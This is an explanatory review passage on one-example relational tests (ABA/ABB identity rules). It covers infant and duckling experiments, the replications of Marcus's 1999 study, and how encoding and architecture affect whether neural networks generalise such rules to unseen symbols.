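# Generalisation from a Single Example: What One-Example Relational Tests Reveal about Neural Network Architectures

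## What a one-example test asks of a network

A one-example relational test measures whether a learner can take an abstract pattern from a single example and continue it with different items. The input might be "p q q r s". The first three letters are a complete example, in which the second and third letters match. The last two letters, "r s", are the query, a second instance that the learner must finish. The right answer is s, because "r s s" has the same pattern as "p q q". If the input is "p q p r s", the first and third letters of the example match instead, so the right answer is r. Psychologists write these patterns as ABB and ABA. A and B are roles, and the letter, syllable or picture in a role is its filler. Both patterns are identity rules, which depend only on which places hold the same filler.

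The test matters because of a long dispute about artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting many numerical connection strengths, or weights. These networks readily learn which items tend to occur together, but critics have argued since the 1990s that standard networks cannot learn a relation, such as sameness, in a form that applies to new items. Alhama and Zuidema (2019) reviewed two decades of the dispute in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* and judged it unsettled. Success could depend on a network's architecture (how its parts connect), its training data or its training method. A one-example test helps to distinguish these factors only if a network must learn the relation to pass.

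In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) used the five-place format above. Each place holds a token, one symbol from a fixed vocabulary. ABA and ABB are equally likely, and every prompt has four different tokens drawn at random, so the score of each rival strategy can be calculated.

| Strategy | "p q q r s" | "p q p r s" | Expected score |
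|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last token | s, right | s, wrong | 50% |
| Repeat the last token but one | r, wrong | r, right | 50% |
| Repeat the third token | q, wrong | p, wrong | 0% |
| Pick any of 10,000 tokens at random | almost always wrong | almost always wrong | 0.01% |
| If the third token equals the second, repeat the last token; otherwise the last but one | s, right | r, right | 100% |

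So the baseline is 50%, which a network reaches once it learns that the answer is always one of the two query tokens.

A table of memorised sequences scores higher when the vocabulary is small. Fifty tokens allow 50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 2 prompts, about 11 million. Li and Webb used two million training prompts at that size, so a table that stored them all and guessed at random on the rest would score about 59%. With 10,000 tokens, two million prompts are about one in ten billion of the possibilities, and the table would do no better than guessing. It has no entry for any prompt containing a token that never occurred in training.

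The winning strategy in the last row is also quite simple, requiring one comparison between two places and one choice between two others. A perfect score is good evidence that a network makes the comparison, but much weaker evidence that it has anything like the variables A and B inside it. Longer patterns require more. Li and Webb also trained networks on ten five-place rules, including ABCBA and AABAB.

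### Controls

A shortcut is a way of getting items right without the relation, and most of the design of these tests goes into blocking shortcuts.

The example and the query share no fillers. If they did, and the input were "p q q p q", a network could find the earlier q, copy whatever came after it, and be right without grasping the pattern. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, describe this lookup, known as associative recall, as one of the most studied tasks of its kind. After "a b ... a", for example, the answer is b. When the query uses r and s, which appear nowhere in the example, the lookup finds nothing to copy.

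The fillers also change at random from trial to trial. The token q may fill role B in one trial and role A in the next, so its identity carries no information about the rule.

Redrawing produces new combinations, but every token in the vocabulary may still have occurred thousands of times in training. A stricter test keeps some fillers out of training. In the smallest case, from *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023), a network learns to label AA and BB as "same" and AB and BA as "different", and must then label CC and CD. Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols Through Binding in External Memory*, used pictures of 100 written characters. In their identity-rule task, they withheld up to 95 of the characters from training and built the test problems only from those. Each problem had a complete first row, such as ABA, and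 a second row missing its last cell, which the network filled from four candidates. The networks trained on ten thousand problems in most conditions and a few hundred in the harshest.

The last control swaps the tokens' roles between training and test. In some of Li and Webb's training sets, certain tokens only ever filled role A and others only role B. A network can then identify the rule from the third token alone, without comparing tokens, because an A-type token there means ABA and a B-type token means ABB. After the swap, a network that uses this shortcut and then picks its answer by position will be wrong every time, while the test will be no harder for a network that compares tokens across positions.

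### The networks, and how they encode symbols

Nearly all the networks in this literature learn by gradient descent, which measures the error on some training items, calculates how that error would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A training run repeats this step thousands or millions of times.

Four architectures recur:

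- A multilayer perceptron (MLP), or plain feedforward network, takes the whole input at once as a single list of numbers and passes it through layers in which every unit connects to every unit of the next.
- A recurrent network takes items one at a time and carries an internal state forward from each step to the next. The LSTM is a common version, with gates that help it hold information for longer.
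- A convolutional network, designed for images, applies the same small filters at every location in a picture.
- A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, lets each position gather information from other positions by attention. Each position produces a query vector and a key vector, and information flows most strongly where a query matches a key. (The query vector is unrelated to the query of the test.)

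In an MLP, the second and third positions of "p q q" feed into separate weights, so nothing in the architecture marks the two q's as the same. Attention compares positions by design. This is a reason to expect transformers to do better, but it does not prove that an MLP cannot learn the comparison.

A network also needs a numerical code for each symbol, and the choice of code can determine the outcome before training starts. A one-hot (or localist) code gives each symbol its own unit, so in a vocabulary of four, p could be 1000 and q could be 0100. Any two symbols are equally different under this code. A distributed code represents each symbol with several units that other symbols also use, such as units for the phonetic features of a syllable.

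The choice of code affects how a network handles new fillers. With a one-hot code, the input unit of an unseen symbol stays at zero throughout training, so gradient descent never adjusts the weights that lead out of it. On the output side, as Alhama and Zuidema explain, training pushes the symbol's unit to stay inactive, because it was never the right answer. With a distributed code, an unseen symbol may be a new mixture of familiar values. Following an argument by the psychologist Gary Marcus, they give an example with three training items, coded 111, 100 and 101. A new item 110 lies within the training space, because each of its values has appeared in that position before. The item 010 lies outside it, because the first unit was never 0, and a standard network would not be expected to predict it.

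An image is already a distributed code, because a new character shares strokes and pixels with old ones. "Unseen" is therefore a weaker condition for images than for one-hot tokens, and success with one does not imply success with the other.

### Three meanings of "one-shot"

The phrase "one-shot learning" has at least three uses in machine learning, and they count different things.

In the first, the network receives one example as part of its input and its weights stay fixed. This usage became standard for language models with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Its one-shot condition supplied a description of the task and a single demonstration. The paper contrasted this with fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training and typically takes thousands of labelled examples or more. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge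 questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstration and 68.0% with one. The demonstration in TriviaQA mostly shows what an answer should look like, whereas in a relational test it shows the rule itself. Without the example "p q q", r and s would be equally good answers to the query "r s".

In the second, "one" counts training items, and the weights do change. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning, which uses rewards for correct answers to adjust the weights, could work as well with one example as with thousands. The paper's explanation is that the model already had the ability.

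In the third, "one" is the number of earlier tasks. A network trains on one task for as many trials as it needs to master it, then faces another, such as a second video game after learning a first.

A one-example relational test is one-shot only in the first sense, because the network has usually had a lot of training beforehand. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens before it was given any demonstrations.

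The first two uses rest on a distinction between in-context and in-weight learning. In-context learning uses examples in the input and leaves the weights unchanged, while in-weight learning stores associations in the weights during training. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) devised a test for each, using images of handwritten characters with number labels. The in-context test used two character classes absent from training, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random each time. The input held four labelled images from each class, followed by an image to label, so the network could get the answer only from the input. Chance accuracy was 50%. In the in-weight test, the network had to label a character it had seen in training but that did not appear among the examples in the input, so it had to rely on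 its weights. Chance accuracy was about 1 in 1,600.

The two kinds of learning compete. Musat and colleagues analysed a small two-layer transformer that learns to recall pairs of tokens, and showed that memorised associations form first. Wherever memory already gives the right answer, gradient descent has almost no error left with which to build the in-context mechanism. The training signal for that mechanism falls to a fraction

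*f*ᵣ + (1 − *f*ᵣ) *f*ᵥ

of its full strength. Here *f*ᵣ is the share of queries about rare tokens, which have no stored partner, and *f*ᵥ is the share of the remaining queries in which the usual partner is wrong. If both are 10%, the fraction is 19%. Redrawing the fillers on every trial should work in the opposite direction, since it leaves little worth memorising. The skill of comparing places and copying a token is still stored in the weights. What the network takes from context is which rule holds on this trial.

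In-context learning is not unique to transformers. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) points to an LSTM that learnt in 2001 to fit functions from examples in its input, before the term existed. Chan and colleagues found that recurrent networks failed to develop in-context learning on data from which transformers of matched size did. The two findings are compatible because the 2001 network was trained specifically for that skill, whereas Chan and colleagues' data only made it possible.

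### Relation and resemblance

In computer vision, one-shot learning usually means recognising a category from one labelled picture. A system already trained on many kinds of object gets one photograph of a motorbike and must find other motorbikes. These also have wheels, handlebars and a similar outline, so a good measure of visual similarity is most of what the system needs.

Similarity of that kind is misleading in a relational test. The string "p q t" matches "p q q" in two of three places and "r s s" matches it in none, yet only "r s s" follows the rule. The same is true of relational match-to-sample, one of the tasks Webb and colleagues used. Given a pair of identical pictures, the network must choose another identical pair over a mismatched one, even though the pictures in the matching pair differ from those in the first.

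Boix-Adserà and colleagues define the idea precisely using templates, which are strings with wildcards in some positions. A string matches a template if replacing each wildcard with a token produces that string, provided that different wildcards receive different tokens and none receives a token already in the template. For example, QQRST matches the template ααβST, but QQQST does not, because α and β would both have to be Q. Both results stay the same if Q is replaced by any other unused letter.

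### Why one example does not fix the rule

The string "p q q" has matching second and third letters. It also ends in q, begins with p, contains a repetition and consists of three letters. Any of these descriptions could be the rule. They give different answers only at the query, which begins "r s". The rule "second equals third" gives "r s s", "ends in q" gives "r s q", and "any three letters" allows any third letter. This is Nelson Goodman's 1950s version of the problem of induction, in which any set of observations supports indefinitely many generalisations.

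Infants face the same ambiguity. In *Decisions, decisions*, Gerken (2005) played nine-month-olds four made-up words for two minutes, taken from the sixteen in a well-known 1999 infant study. One group heard *leledi*, *wiwidi*, *jijidi* and *dededi*, which all follow the AAB pattern and end in *di*. They then listened about equally long to new words that kept the AAB pattern and new words that broke it (10.7 and 10.2 seconds). A group whose words had four different endings listened longer to the words that kept the pattern (13.5 and 10.1 seconds). When the test words for the *di* case also contained *di*, such as *kokodi* and *kodiko*, infants again showed a preference, so what they had learnt from the *di* words was tied to that syllable.

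Alhama and Zuidema describe a model by Michael Frank and Joshua Tenenbaum in which a rule that permits *n* strings gives each of them probability 1/*n*, so narrower rules gain more from an example that fits. With 50 tokens, the identity rule "second equals third, first different" permits 50 × 49 = 2,450 strings and "ends in q" permits 2,500, so "p q q" is about equally probable under both. The combined rule "second equals third, and both are q" permits only 49, which makes "p q q" 50 times as probable as it is under the identity rule. But the combined rule cannot complete "r s". A learner will answer s only if it favoured the identity rule by more than 50 to 1 before seeing the example. With 10,000 tokens, the required ratio rises to 10,000 to 1.

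For infants, that prior preference may come from experience of language. In *Surprise! Infants consider possible bases of generalization for a single input example*, Gerken, Dawson and colleagues (2014) played nine-month-olds a single word, *leledi* or *ledile*, sixteen times in about 21 seconds. The infants then distinguished AAB from ABA in new syllables. When the word was *lelezhi* or *lezhile*, which contain the rare consonant in "vision", they did so only if the new words also contained *zhi*. The researchers reason that repeated syllables and "zh" are both unusual in English, and that infants generalise over the features their expectations don't explain. *Learning multiple rules simultaneously* proposes instead that infants track repetitions and word endings by separate mechanisms, and that the more noticeable feature drives their behaviour. In both accounts, what infants learn depends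 on more than the example itself.

For a network trained on the ABA/ABB task, the preference comes from the training items. Their correct answer is always a token from the query, never from the example, so a network that followed the rule "ends in q" would have been wrong on every ABB item. By the time of the test, gradient descent has had millions of chances to remove that rule and others like it. The two remaining candidates are ABA and ABB, and one example is enough to choose between them.

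## Infants, ducklings and early recurrent networks

The word lists in Gerken's experiments came from a study of seven-month-olds that Gary Marcus and three colleagues published in *Science* in 1999. The study tested whether infants could pick up a pattern from a couple of minutes of speech and recognise it in syllables they had not heard before. Marcus and his colleagues also gave the task to a neural network, which failed, and much of the later dispute has been about why it failed.

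### Sixteen infants and 48 strings

In the first experiment, 16 infants listened to a synthetic voice for about two minutes. Some heard ABA strings, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and the others heard ABB strings, such as "ga ti ti" and "li na na". There were 16 different strings, each played three times, so an infant heard 48 complete instances of one rule before the test began, rather than a single example. The infants also had seven months of everyday listening experience.

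The test used new syllables. A light flashed on one side of the infant, and a speaker behind it repeated a single string, such as "wo fe wo" or "wo fe fe", until the infant looked away for two seconds or until 15 seconds had passed. Looking time was the measure of interest. Infants looked at the light for an average of 6.3 seconds when the string had the pattern they had been hearing, and 9.0 seconds when it had the other one. Fifteen of the 16 infants looked longer when they heard the unfamiliar pattern.

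Two further experiments ruled out simpler ways of passing the test. Some of the ABA strings in the first experiment, including "ga ti ga", had a voiced consonant (one that uses the vocal cords), then an unvoiced one, then a voiced one. The ABA test strings had the same sequence and the ABB test strings did not, so an infant could have passed by remembering it. The second experiment used only voiced consonants during the exposure, and infants still looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern, for an average of 7.35 seconds against 5.6. The third compared AAB with ABB. Both patterns contain a syllable that immediately repeats, so infants could not tell them apart just by noticing a repetition. All 16 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern, for an average of 8.5 seconds against 6.4.

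An infant could still pass the third experiment by checking whether the last two syllables match. This check is simpler than the full pattern, but it is still an identity rule that the infant would have to apply to new syllables.

Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants have at least two learning mechanisms. One tracks how often items follow one another, and the other handles variables, in rules such as "the first item is the same as the third". The evidence for the second is a difference of two or three seconds in average looking time, and the infants never had to complete a string. A network could match that result by responding slightly differently to ABA and ABB, and still be unable to complete "r s" correctly.

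### Attempts to repeat the result

*The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams, 2019) pooled 63 of the experiments that followed, with 1,318 infants in all. The average effect was 0.25 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.40. The first experiment of 1999 had an effect of about 1.1 on roughly the same measure. Results varied between studies by much more than chance would produce. Infants did better with speech than with other stimuli, apparently because speech is meaningful to them, as faces and pictures of dogs also are. They also did better with ABB patterns than with AAB patterns.

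The same researchers checked whether selective publication could explain the positive findings. If a literature consists only of chance findings, its significant p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. The p-values in these studies clustered near zero, which suggests that at least some of the effects are real.

Two large replications, with methods and analyses fixed in advance, have since found no effect. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, tested 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories, using the original syllable recordings and procedure. The infants looked for 6.52 seconds at the familiar pattern and 6.60 seconds at the other. The data were about three times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one. Because of technical faults, one laboratory played the test strings in a fixed order and another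 lost the last three trials for ten infants, but no laboratory found a difference close to the original one. Geambașu and colleagues suggest that synthetic English syllables may have been so strange to Dutch infants that they attended to the sounds rather than the structure.

The second replication, *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambașu and colleagues, 2025), was much larger. It tested 839 infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories and found strong evidence of no effect. Age, experimental method and whether the infant was growing up with one language or several made no significant difference. Of the 31 separate samples, 30 showed no evidence of rule learning. *Brief Report*, which followed 86 of these infants over six months, found no evidence of it at either age.

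Infants may still be learning the rule without it showing in their looking times. Marcus's infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern, while Gerken's nine-month-olds listened longer to the familiar one. If a sample includes infants with each preference, the average difference can be close to zero even if every infant tells the patterns apart. Age may matter too. Geambașu and colleagues point out that Gerken first tested seven-month-olds on AAB and ABB, without success, before turning to older infants and a different pair of patterns. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) review a decade of such joint projects and conclude that larger samples cannot remove some of the methods' limitations.

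The dispute about networks began with the claim that seven-month-olds can generalise this way after two minutes of exposure and a standard network cannot. The claim about infants is now doubtful, but that does not affect the claim about networks.

### Ducklings and a single pair

An experiment with newly hatched ducklings comes closer to a one-example test. Ducklings imprint, meaning that soon after hatching they learn to recognise and follow a moving object, normally their mother. Martinho and Kacelnik (2016), in *Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of "same or different"*, briefly showed each duckling one pair of moving objects that were either the same or different in shape or colour. Each duckling then chose between two new pairs, one with matching objects and one without.

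The University of Oxford's statement on the research, *Bird-brained?* (2016), gives the example of a duckling that first sees two spheres. It might then have to choose between two matching pyramids and a mismatched cube and cuboid. None of these shapes appeared in the first pair, so the duckling cannot rely on a preference for familiar shapes. About three-quarters of the ducklings preferred the pair with the relation they had imprinted on, compared with the half expected by chance. They did equally well with "same" and "different", and with shapes and colours. The ducklings had received no rewards, whereas pigeons and baboons have needed long courses of rewarded trials to learn the same distinction.

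There is a simpler perceptual explanation. A pair of identical objects is more uniform and more symmetrical than a pair of different ones. With only two objects, the test cannot distinguish a duckling that imprinted on the relation from one that imprinted on the amount of variety it saw, because both would make the same choices.

A later Oxford experiment with 36 ducklings showed that variety can have an effect of its own. One group of 12 followed cubes whose faces had squares of several colours, and another followed cubes in a single colour. Given a choice between a new multicoloured cube and a new single-coloured one, 10 of the 12 ducklings in the first group preferred the multicoloured cube at the first test. The second group had no significant preference and behaved much like ducklings with no exposure. The evidence for imprinting on uniformity is therefore weak. This is a problem for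 the simpler explanation, because the ducklings in the original experiment did as well with "same" as with "different". But the later experiment was small, and its single-coloured test cubes were in new colours while the multicoloured ones reused old colours.

A learner that measured only variety would fail the test with "p q q r s", because "r s r" and "r s s" each contain two different letters, one of them twice, and differ only in where the repetition falls. The duckling result shows that an animal can carry something abstract from one pair to another with no training on the task, but not that a duckling could distinguish ABA from ABB.

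### Why the recurrent network failed

The network in the 1999 paper was a simple recurrent network, a design Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990, and its task was to predict the next syllable. Its hidden layer (the layer between input and output) receives the current syllable and a copy of its own previous state, so it can retain some trace of the first "ga" until the end of "ga ti ga". The syllables had one-hot codes, and gradient descent's weight-update rules show how such codes make the network fail.

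Suppose that the network trains on ABA strings and then has to continue "wo fe", where the right answer is "wo". During training, gradient descent changes the weight from input unit *i* to hidden unit *j* by

Δ*w*ᵢⱼ = −*η* *δ*ⱼ *x*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the activity of the input unit, *δ*ⱼ is the error signal that reaches the hidden unit, and *η* is a small constant that sets the step size. The unit for "wo" is at zero in every training string, so the product is zero however large the error is. When "wo" appears in the test, the weights from its unit still have their random starting values, so it produces an arbitrary pattern in the hidden layer, and "fe" then adds another.

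The weights on the output side do change, but in the wrong direction. In the simplest case, the weight from hidden unit *j* to output unit *k* changes by

Δ*v*ⱼₖ = −*η* (*y*ₖ − *t*ₖ) *h*ⱼ

where *y*ₖ is the network's output, *t*ₖ is the target and *h*ⱼ is the activity of the hidden unit. The target for "wo" is zero at every step, because "wo" is never the next syllable in training. The output is always slightly above zero, and hidden activities in networks of this type are usually positive. So each step lowers the weight a little further.

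A network with this code would fail on an unseen symbol even if the rule were "repeat the last syllable", so the failure doesn't depend on how difficult ABA is.

A phonetic code avoids the problem of silent units, since "wo" would share features with syllables from training. This is one reason Marcus and his colleagues ran a second experiment. A network with a unit for voicing could pass the first experiment by learning the sequence voiced, unvoiced, voiced. In the second experiment, every syllable in the exposure was voiced, so the network would have had no chance to learn what follows an unvoiced consonant.

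They argued only against the kind of neural network then in common use, which has no explicit variables. They cited a 1997 design by John Hummel and Keith Holyoak as one that has such variables and might account for the infants' behaviour.

### Replies from the network side

Several researchers soon offered networks that seemed to succeed. Mark Seidenberg and Elman changed the encoding of syllables to a distributed code and pretrained their network to detect repeated items in a sequence. They then trained it to classify strings as ABA or ABB. Weyde and Kopparti (2018), in *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks*, note that Elman reported 100% accuracy, but on only four test items. Random guessing between two answers would get all four right one time in 16. Vilcu and Hadley later tried and failed to reproduce the result.

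It is reasonable to give a network some earlier experience, because infants have it too. But a network can learn to detect repetition from labels only if somebody who already knows the relation supplies them. The infants heard only strings that followed their rule, and nobody told them which strings broke it. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) recount in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* that Marcus dismissed training with such negative examples as unrealistically strong. Geiger and colleagues accept his objection for language learning but not for learning in general, since crows, baboons and children often get feedback on their mistakes.

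Gerry Altmann and Zoltán Dienes changed the network itself, using an extended simple recurrent network originally designed to model how people who know one artificial language learn a second one faster if it has the same structure. Marcus objected that the model needs sample sentences from the second language before it can transfer anything, whereas the infants had none before their test. Vilcu and Hadley could not reproduce Altmann and Dienes's result either. They also found that a third model, by Shultz and Bale, did not generalise, but Shultz and others disputed this.

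In a later reply, in 2013, Jon Willits went back to Marcus's own network to examine what it had learnt, as Huang, Huebner and Willits (2022) describe in *Generalization and Transfer Learning in Neural Networks*. The recurrent weights did encode the pattern of alternation or repetition, but strong inhibitory weights to the unused output units kept it from showing in the output. After a little training on new syllables, the network learnt strings that followed the old rule much faster than strings that broke it. Willits's explanation is that the network already had an A category and a B category and had learnt their order, so for strings that followed the rule it only had to learn which category each new syllable belonged to.

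This is good evidence that the network had stored something more general than links between particular syllables, but it is less clear whether it had stored identity. No syllable changed roles in the 1999 materials. In the first experiment, for example, "ga", "li", "ni" and "ta" were always A, and "ti", "na", "gi" and "la" were always B. A network could therefore learn that an A-type syllable comes third without learning that it must be the same syllable that came first.

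Huang and colleagues found a similar benefit in a network that named coloured shapes on an eight-by-eight grid. They first trained it for two million trials with shapes in only one half of the grid. It then named shapes perfectly in that half but performed at chance in the other, because the input weights from the empty half had never changed. When training moved to the whole grid, some of these networks named every shape correctly within 100,000 trials, while networks without the earlier training took at least 600,000. A one-example test doesn't allow this further training, so a network of this kind would still fail it.

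### Adding comparison units

Weyde and Kopparti repeated the basic experiment with four standard networks: an MLP, a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a GRU, a recurrent network with gates similar to an LSTM's. They used one-hot codes for 12 letters, six for training and the other six for validation and testing. The six training letters allow only 30 ABA strings. All four networks fitted the training strings perfectly within ten passes through the data.

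All four networks failed on new letters, scoring 50%, which is chance, at telling ABA from ABB. The recurrent networks reached 55% at telling one of these patterns from all the others. They scored 0% at predicting the third letter, although a random guess among 12 letters would be right 8.3% of the time. This was mostly because the networks predicted only letters from the training set, as expected from the argument about output weights.

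Untrained weights explain only part of the failure. In another experiment, Weyde and Kopparti used all 12 letters in both training and test and kept only the strings separate. If "ded" was in the test set, for example, then "ede" was not. Every input unit was now active at some point in training, but accuracy was still 50%. They attributed this to the lack of any built-in link between positions. A standard network would have to learn separately for each letter which units belong together, and it could fit the training strings without doing so.

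Their remedy, Relation Based Patterns, builds the comparison into the network. For every pair of positions, extra units compute the absolute difference |*x* − *y*| between each input unit in one position and its counterpart in the other. A second kind of unit adds up these differences for each pair. With one-hot codes, the sum is 0 if the two letters are the same and 2 if they are not. For "p q q", the sums are 2 for the first and second positions, 2 for the first and third, and 0 for the second and third. The weights in this part of the network are fixed, so the sums are just as accurate for unseen symbols. The network still has to learn from examples which of the sums matters.

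| What the network receives | Telling ABA from ABB | Predicting the third letter of ABA |
|---|---|---|
| No comparisons | 50% | 0% |
| Differences between single units, added to the input | 50–65% | 0–16% |
| Sums for each pair of positions, added to the input | 75% | 0–18% |
| Sums for each pair of positions, added to the hidden layer | 100% | 0–20% |
| Sums, plus a built-in route from a matching position back to its letter | not applicable | 100% |

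The ranges cover the different types of network. Only the LSTM scored above zero on prediction without the built-in route. Recognising the pattern and continuing it are different problems. To continue "r s" after learning ABB, the network must predict that the next letter will match the second one and then convert that prediction into the letter s. Weyde and Kopparti had to build that last step into the network too.

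In the table, the same sums gave 75% at the input and 100% at the hidden layer, though they hold the same information in both places. This may be because a network that receives the sums at the input also receives all the letters there and can fit the training strings from the letters instead, but Weyde and Kopparti treat the cause as an open question.

The extra units did not stop the networks from learning about particular letters. In a task whose four classes depended on both the pattern and the first letter, a standard MLP scored 23% and a simple recurrent network scored 42%, but both reached 100% with the sums in the hidden layer. The version with the built-in route also slightly improved predictions of the next character in English books and the next note in folk songs.

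These experiments show that a ready-made comparison is enough for generalisation, but they leave open whether one is necessary, because every standard network in them used one-hot codes and was trained on very few strings.

### Ordinary networks with a different code

Geiger and colleagues used ordinary networks but changed how the symbols were encoded. Each symbol was a list of random numbers, such as ten values for a network with ten input units per symbol. No unit stays at zero under this code, so training adjusts every weight. They called such codes non-featural because no single unit stands for a symbol or for a property such as "red". The test symbols were lists of random numbers that never appeared in training.

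In the simplest task, equality, an MLP with one hidden layer received two symbols and had to classify them as the same or different. No pair appeared twice, and the two symbols matched in half the pairs in both training and test. The model's accuracy was above chance almost immediately, but it needed more than 1,000 examples to become nearly perfect on unseen symbols.

Geiger and colleagues also worked out by hand a set of weights that solves the task. The hidden units in this network pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. If one unit receives *a* − *b* and another receives *b* − *a*, one outputs zero and the other outputs the size of the difference, so their sum is |*a* − *b*|. Adding these sums over all the input units gives zero only if the symbols are identical. Weyde and Kopparti built in special units to compute this total, but ordinary weights can produce it too.

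Such a solution is never perfect. The network's output changes smoothly with its input, so if it accepts a symbol paired with itself, it must also accept that symbol paired with an extremely similar one. This margin of error can be made as small as one likes, but not zero. A further complication, discussed in a later section, is Boix-Adserà and colleagues' proof that fully connected networks fail on a class of relational tasks with unseen symbols.

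The second task was closer to the infant experiment. Geiger and colleagues trained an LSTM only on strings that followed the ABA rule. The 20 training symbols gave 20 × 19 = 380 strings, which the network went through many times. To remove the output problem, they had the network predict a list of numbers instead of choosing from a fixed vocabulary. Its answer was whichever symbol, old or new, had the nearest code. In the test, the network received the first symbol of a string, drawn from a set not used in training, and had to produce any different symbol and then the first one again.

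The LSTM learnt to do this with high accuracy, but only after tens of thousands of training presentations, whereas each infant in the 1999 study heard 48 strings. It was nearly perfect on the training strings long before it could handle new ones. It also had only one rule to learn, so it never had to infer from an example whether ABA or ABB applied.

Generalisation here depends largely on how the symbols are encoded. A network that copies one-hot symbols from input to output needs a separate connection for each symbol, so training on one does not help it copy another. If the symbols are lists of numbers, the network can use the same few connections for all of them. In the main version of the LSTM experiment, each symbol was a list of two numbers, so a new symbol was a new point on a plane where the network had already seen 20 others. By Marcus's standard, many of these new symbols would fall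 inside the training space, and a critic could fairly call this interpolation. Geiger and colleagues answer that the training and test pairs in their equality task have nothing in common except that both consist of number lists of the same length.

Geiger and colleagues' result narrows Marcus's original claim. They agree that networks with one-hot codes cannot extend equality to unseen symbols, but deny that this holds for networks in general. Beyond that, their study is difficult to compare with Weyde and Kopparti's, because their equality network used a different code and also had many more distinct examples. Neither study varied one of these factors while holding the other fixed.

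The last two experiments used equality of equalities. The network receives two pairs and must answer "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. The psychologist David Premack had suggested that language might make this kind of reasoning possible.

| Task | Network | Training examples | Accuracy on unseen symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | MLP, one hidden layer | upwards of 1,000 | nearly perfect |
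| ABA strings | LSTM | 380 strings, repeated to tens of thousands of presentations | high |
| Equality of equalities | MLP, one hidden layer | nearly 100,000 | solved the task |
| Equality of equalities | MLP, two hidden layers | more than 20,000 | best level reached |
| Equality of equalities | equality network, used three times | none on this task | above chance |
| Equality of equalities | equality network, used three times | up to 2,000 on this task | nearly perfect |

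These figures come from the best settings in a wide search, so a typical network may do worse. Geiger and colleagues also tried first training the symbols' codes on unrelated yes-or-no properties to give them some structure. The networks then learned equality faster, and the two-layer network needed roughly half as many examples to learn equality of equalities. The extra training made no clear difference to the ABA task.

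The network in the last two rows had already learnt simple equality. Geiger and colleagues applied it to the first pair, then to the second, and then to the two resulting hidden-layer patterns. With no training on the new task, it performed above chance but was far from reliable. It tended to output "no", and the case in which both pairs were mismatched remained the hardest even after more training. The hand-made solution may explain why. Its weights set the hidden layer to zero for every identical pair, so two identical pairs produce the same pattern. Two mismatched pairs usually produce different patterns, so a network that compares the patterns will wrongly classify them as different.

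Chimpanzees benefit similarly from earlier training. In a 1997 experiment, chimpanzees that had already learnt to judge same and different passed a task of this kind without any language training, and those that had not learnt this failed. The network had more help than the chimpanzees, because Geiger and colleagues connected its three comparisons for it. It did not have to discover that the task was one comparison built on two others.

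## Learning a relational class from one labelled scene

Networks in the dispute over the 1999 infant study had to recognise or continue a string, but a relational test can also use labels. The learner receives one labelled scene and then has to find the new scenes whose objects stand in the same relations. In *Discovering Objects and Their Relations from Entangled Scene Representations*, Raposo, Santoro and colleagues (2017) gave this task to a network with an external memory. It did well when a component called a relation network processed each scene first, but stayed at chance when an MLP replaced that component.

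### Scenes that share only their relations

Each scene was a table of numbers with 16 rows, one per object, giving the object's position, colour, size and shape. There were four types of object and four objects of each type. A class was a set of directed links between types. If a link ran from blue squares to orange squares, for example, the blue squares could be anywhere, and each orange square was close to a blue one, at

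(*x* + *d* cos *θ*, *y* + *d* sin *θ*)

where (*x*, *y*) is the position of the blue square, *d* is a random distance above a fixed minimum and *θ* is a random angle. In other scenes the links concerned colour, and a linked object had nearly the same colour as its partner.

Two scenes from the same class may have no positions or colours in common, and no single object is enough to identify the class. Raposo and colleagues also blocked a shortcut by fixing the number of objects of each type. In a real kitchen, for example, a network could guess that the chairs stand around the table, not the reverse, because there are more chairs.

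The one-shot test ran in episodes of 50 scenes from five classes. The network had to label each scene, and received the correct label one step later, together with the next scene. The labels were reassigned at random between episodes, so the network could not store a fixed label for each class in its weights. Instead, it had to store a scene and its label in memory, then retrieve the label when another scene of that class arrived. Training lasted 500,000 episodes, or 25 million scene presentations, with classes drawn from a pool of 1,900.

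The test used 100 classes that never occurred in training. Accuracy on the first scene of a class was at chance (20% with five labels), because the network had not yet received a labelled example of that class. Accuracy was 76% on the second scene, after one labelled example, 93% by the fifth and 96% by the tenth. With an MLP in front, accuracy stayed at chance however many labelled scenes the network had received.

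The 76% may slightly overstate how much the network can learn from one example. When a class appears for the second time, the memory often already holds several labelled scenes from the other four classes, so the network may be able to rule those classes out.

This test also differs from ABA and ABB because its rule is new, whereas those tests use familiar rules with symbols that may be unseen. The positions and colours come from the same ranges as in training. The network probably had to recognise a new combination of familiar relations, since four types allow only twelve directed links between different types, and each link almost certainly occurred many times across the 1,900 training classes.

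### One function for every pair

The relation network computes

*r* = *f*( Σᵢ,ⱼ *g*(*o*ᵢ, *o*ⱼ) )

Here *o*ᵢ and *o*ⱼ are two objects, each a list of features. A small MLP, *g*, turns each pair of objects into a list of numbers, using the same weights for every pair. The network adds up these lists, and a second MLP, *f*, turns the sum into the output. The output is therefore the same whatever order the lists are added in.

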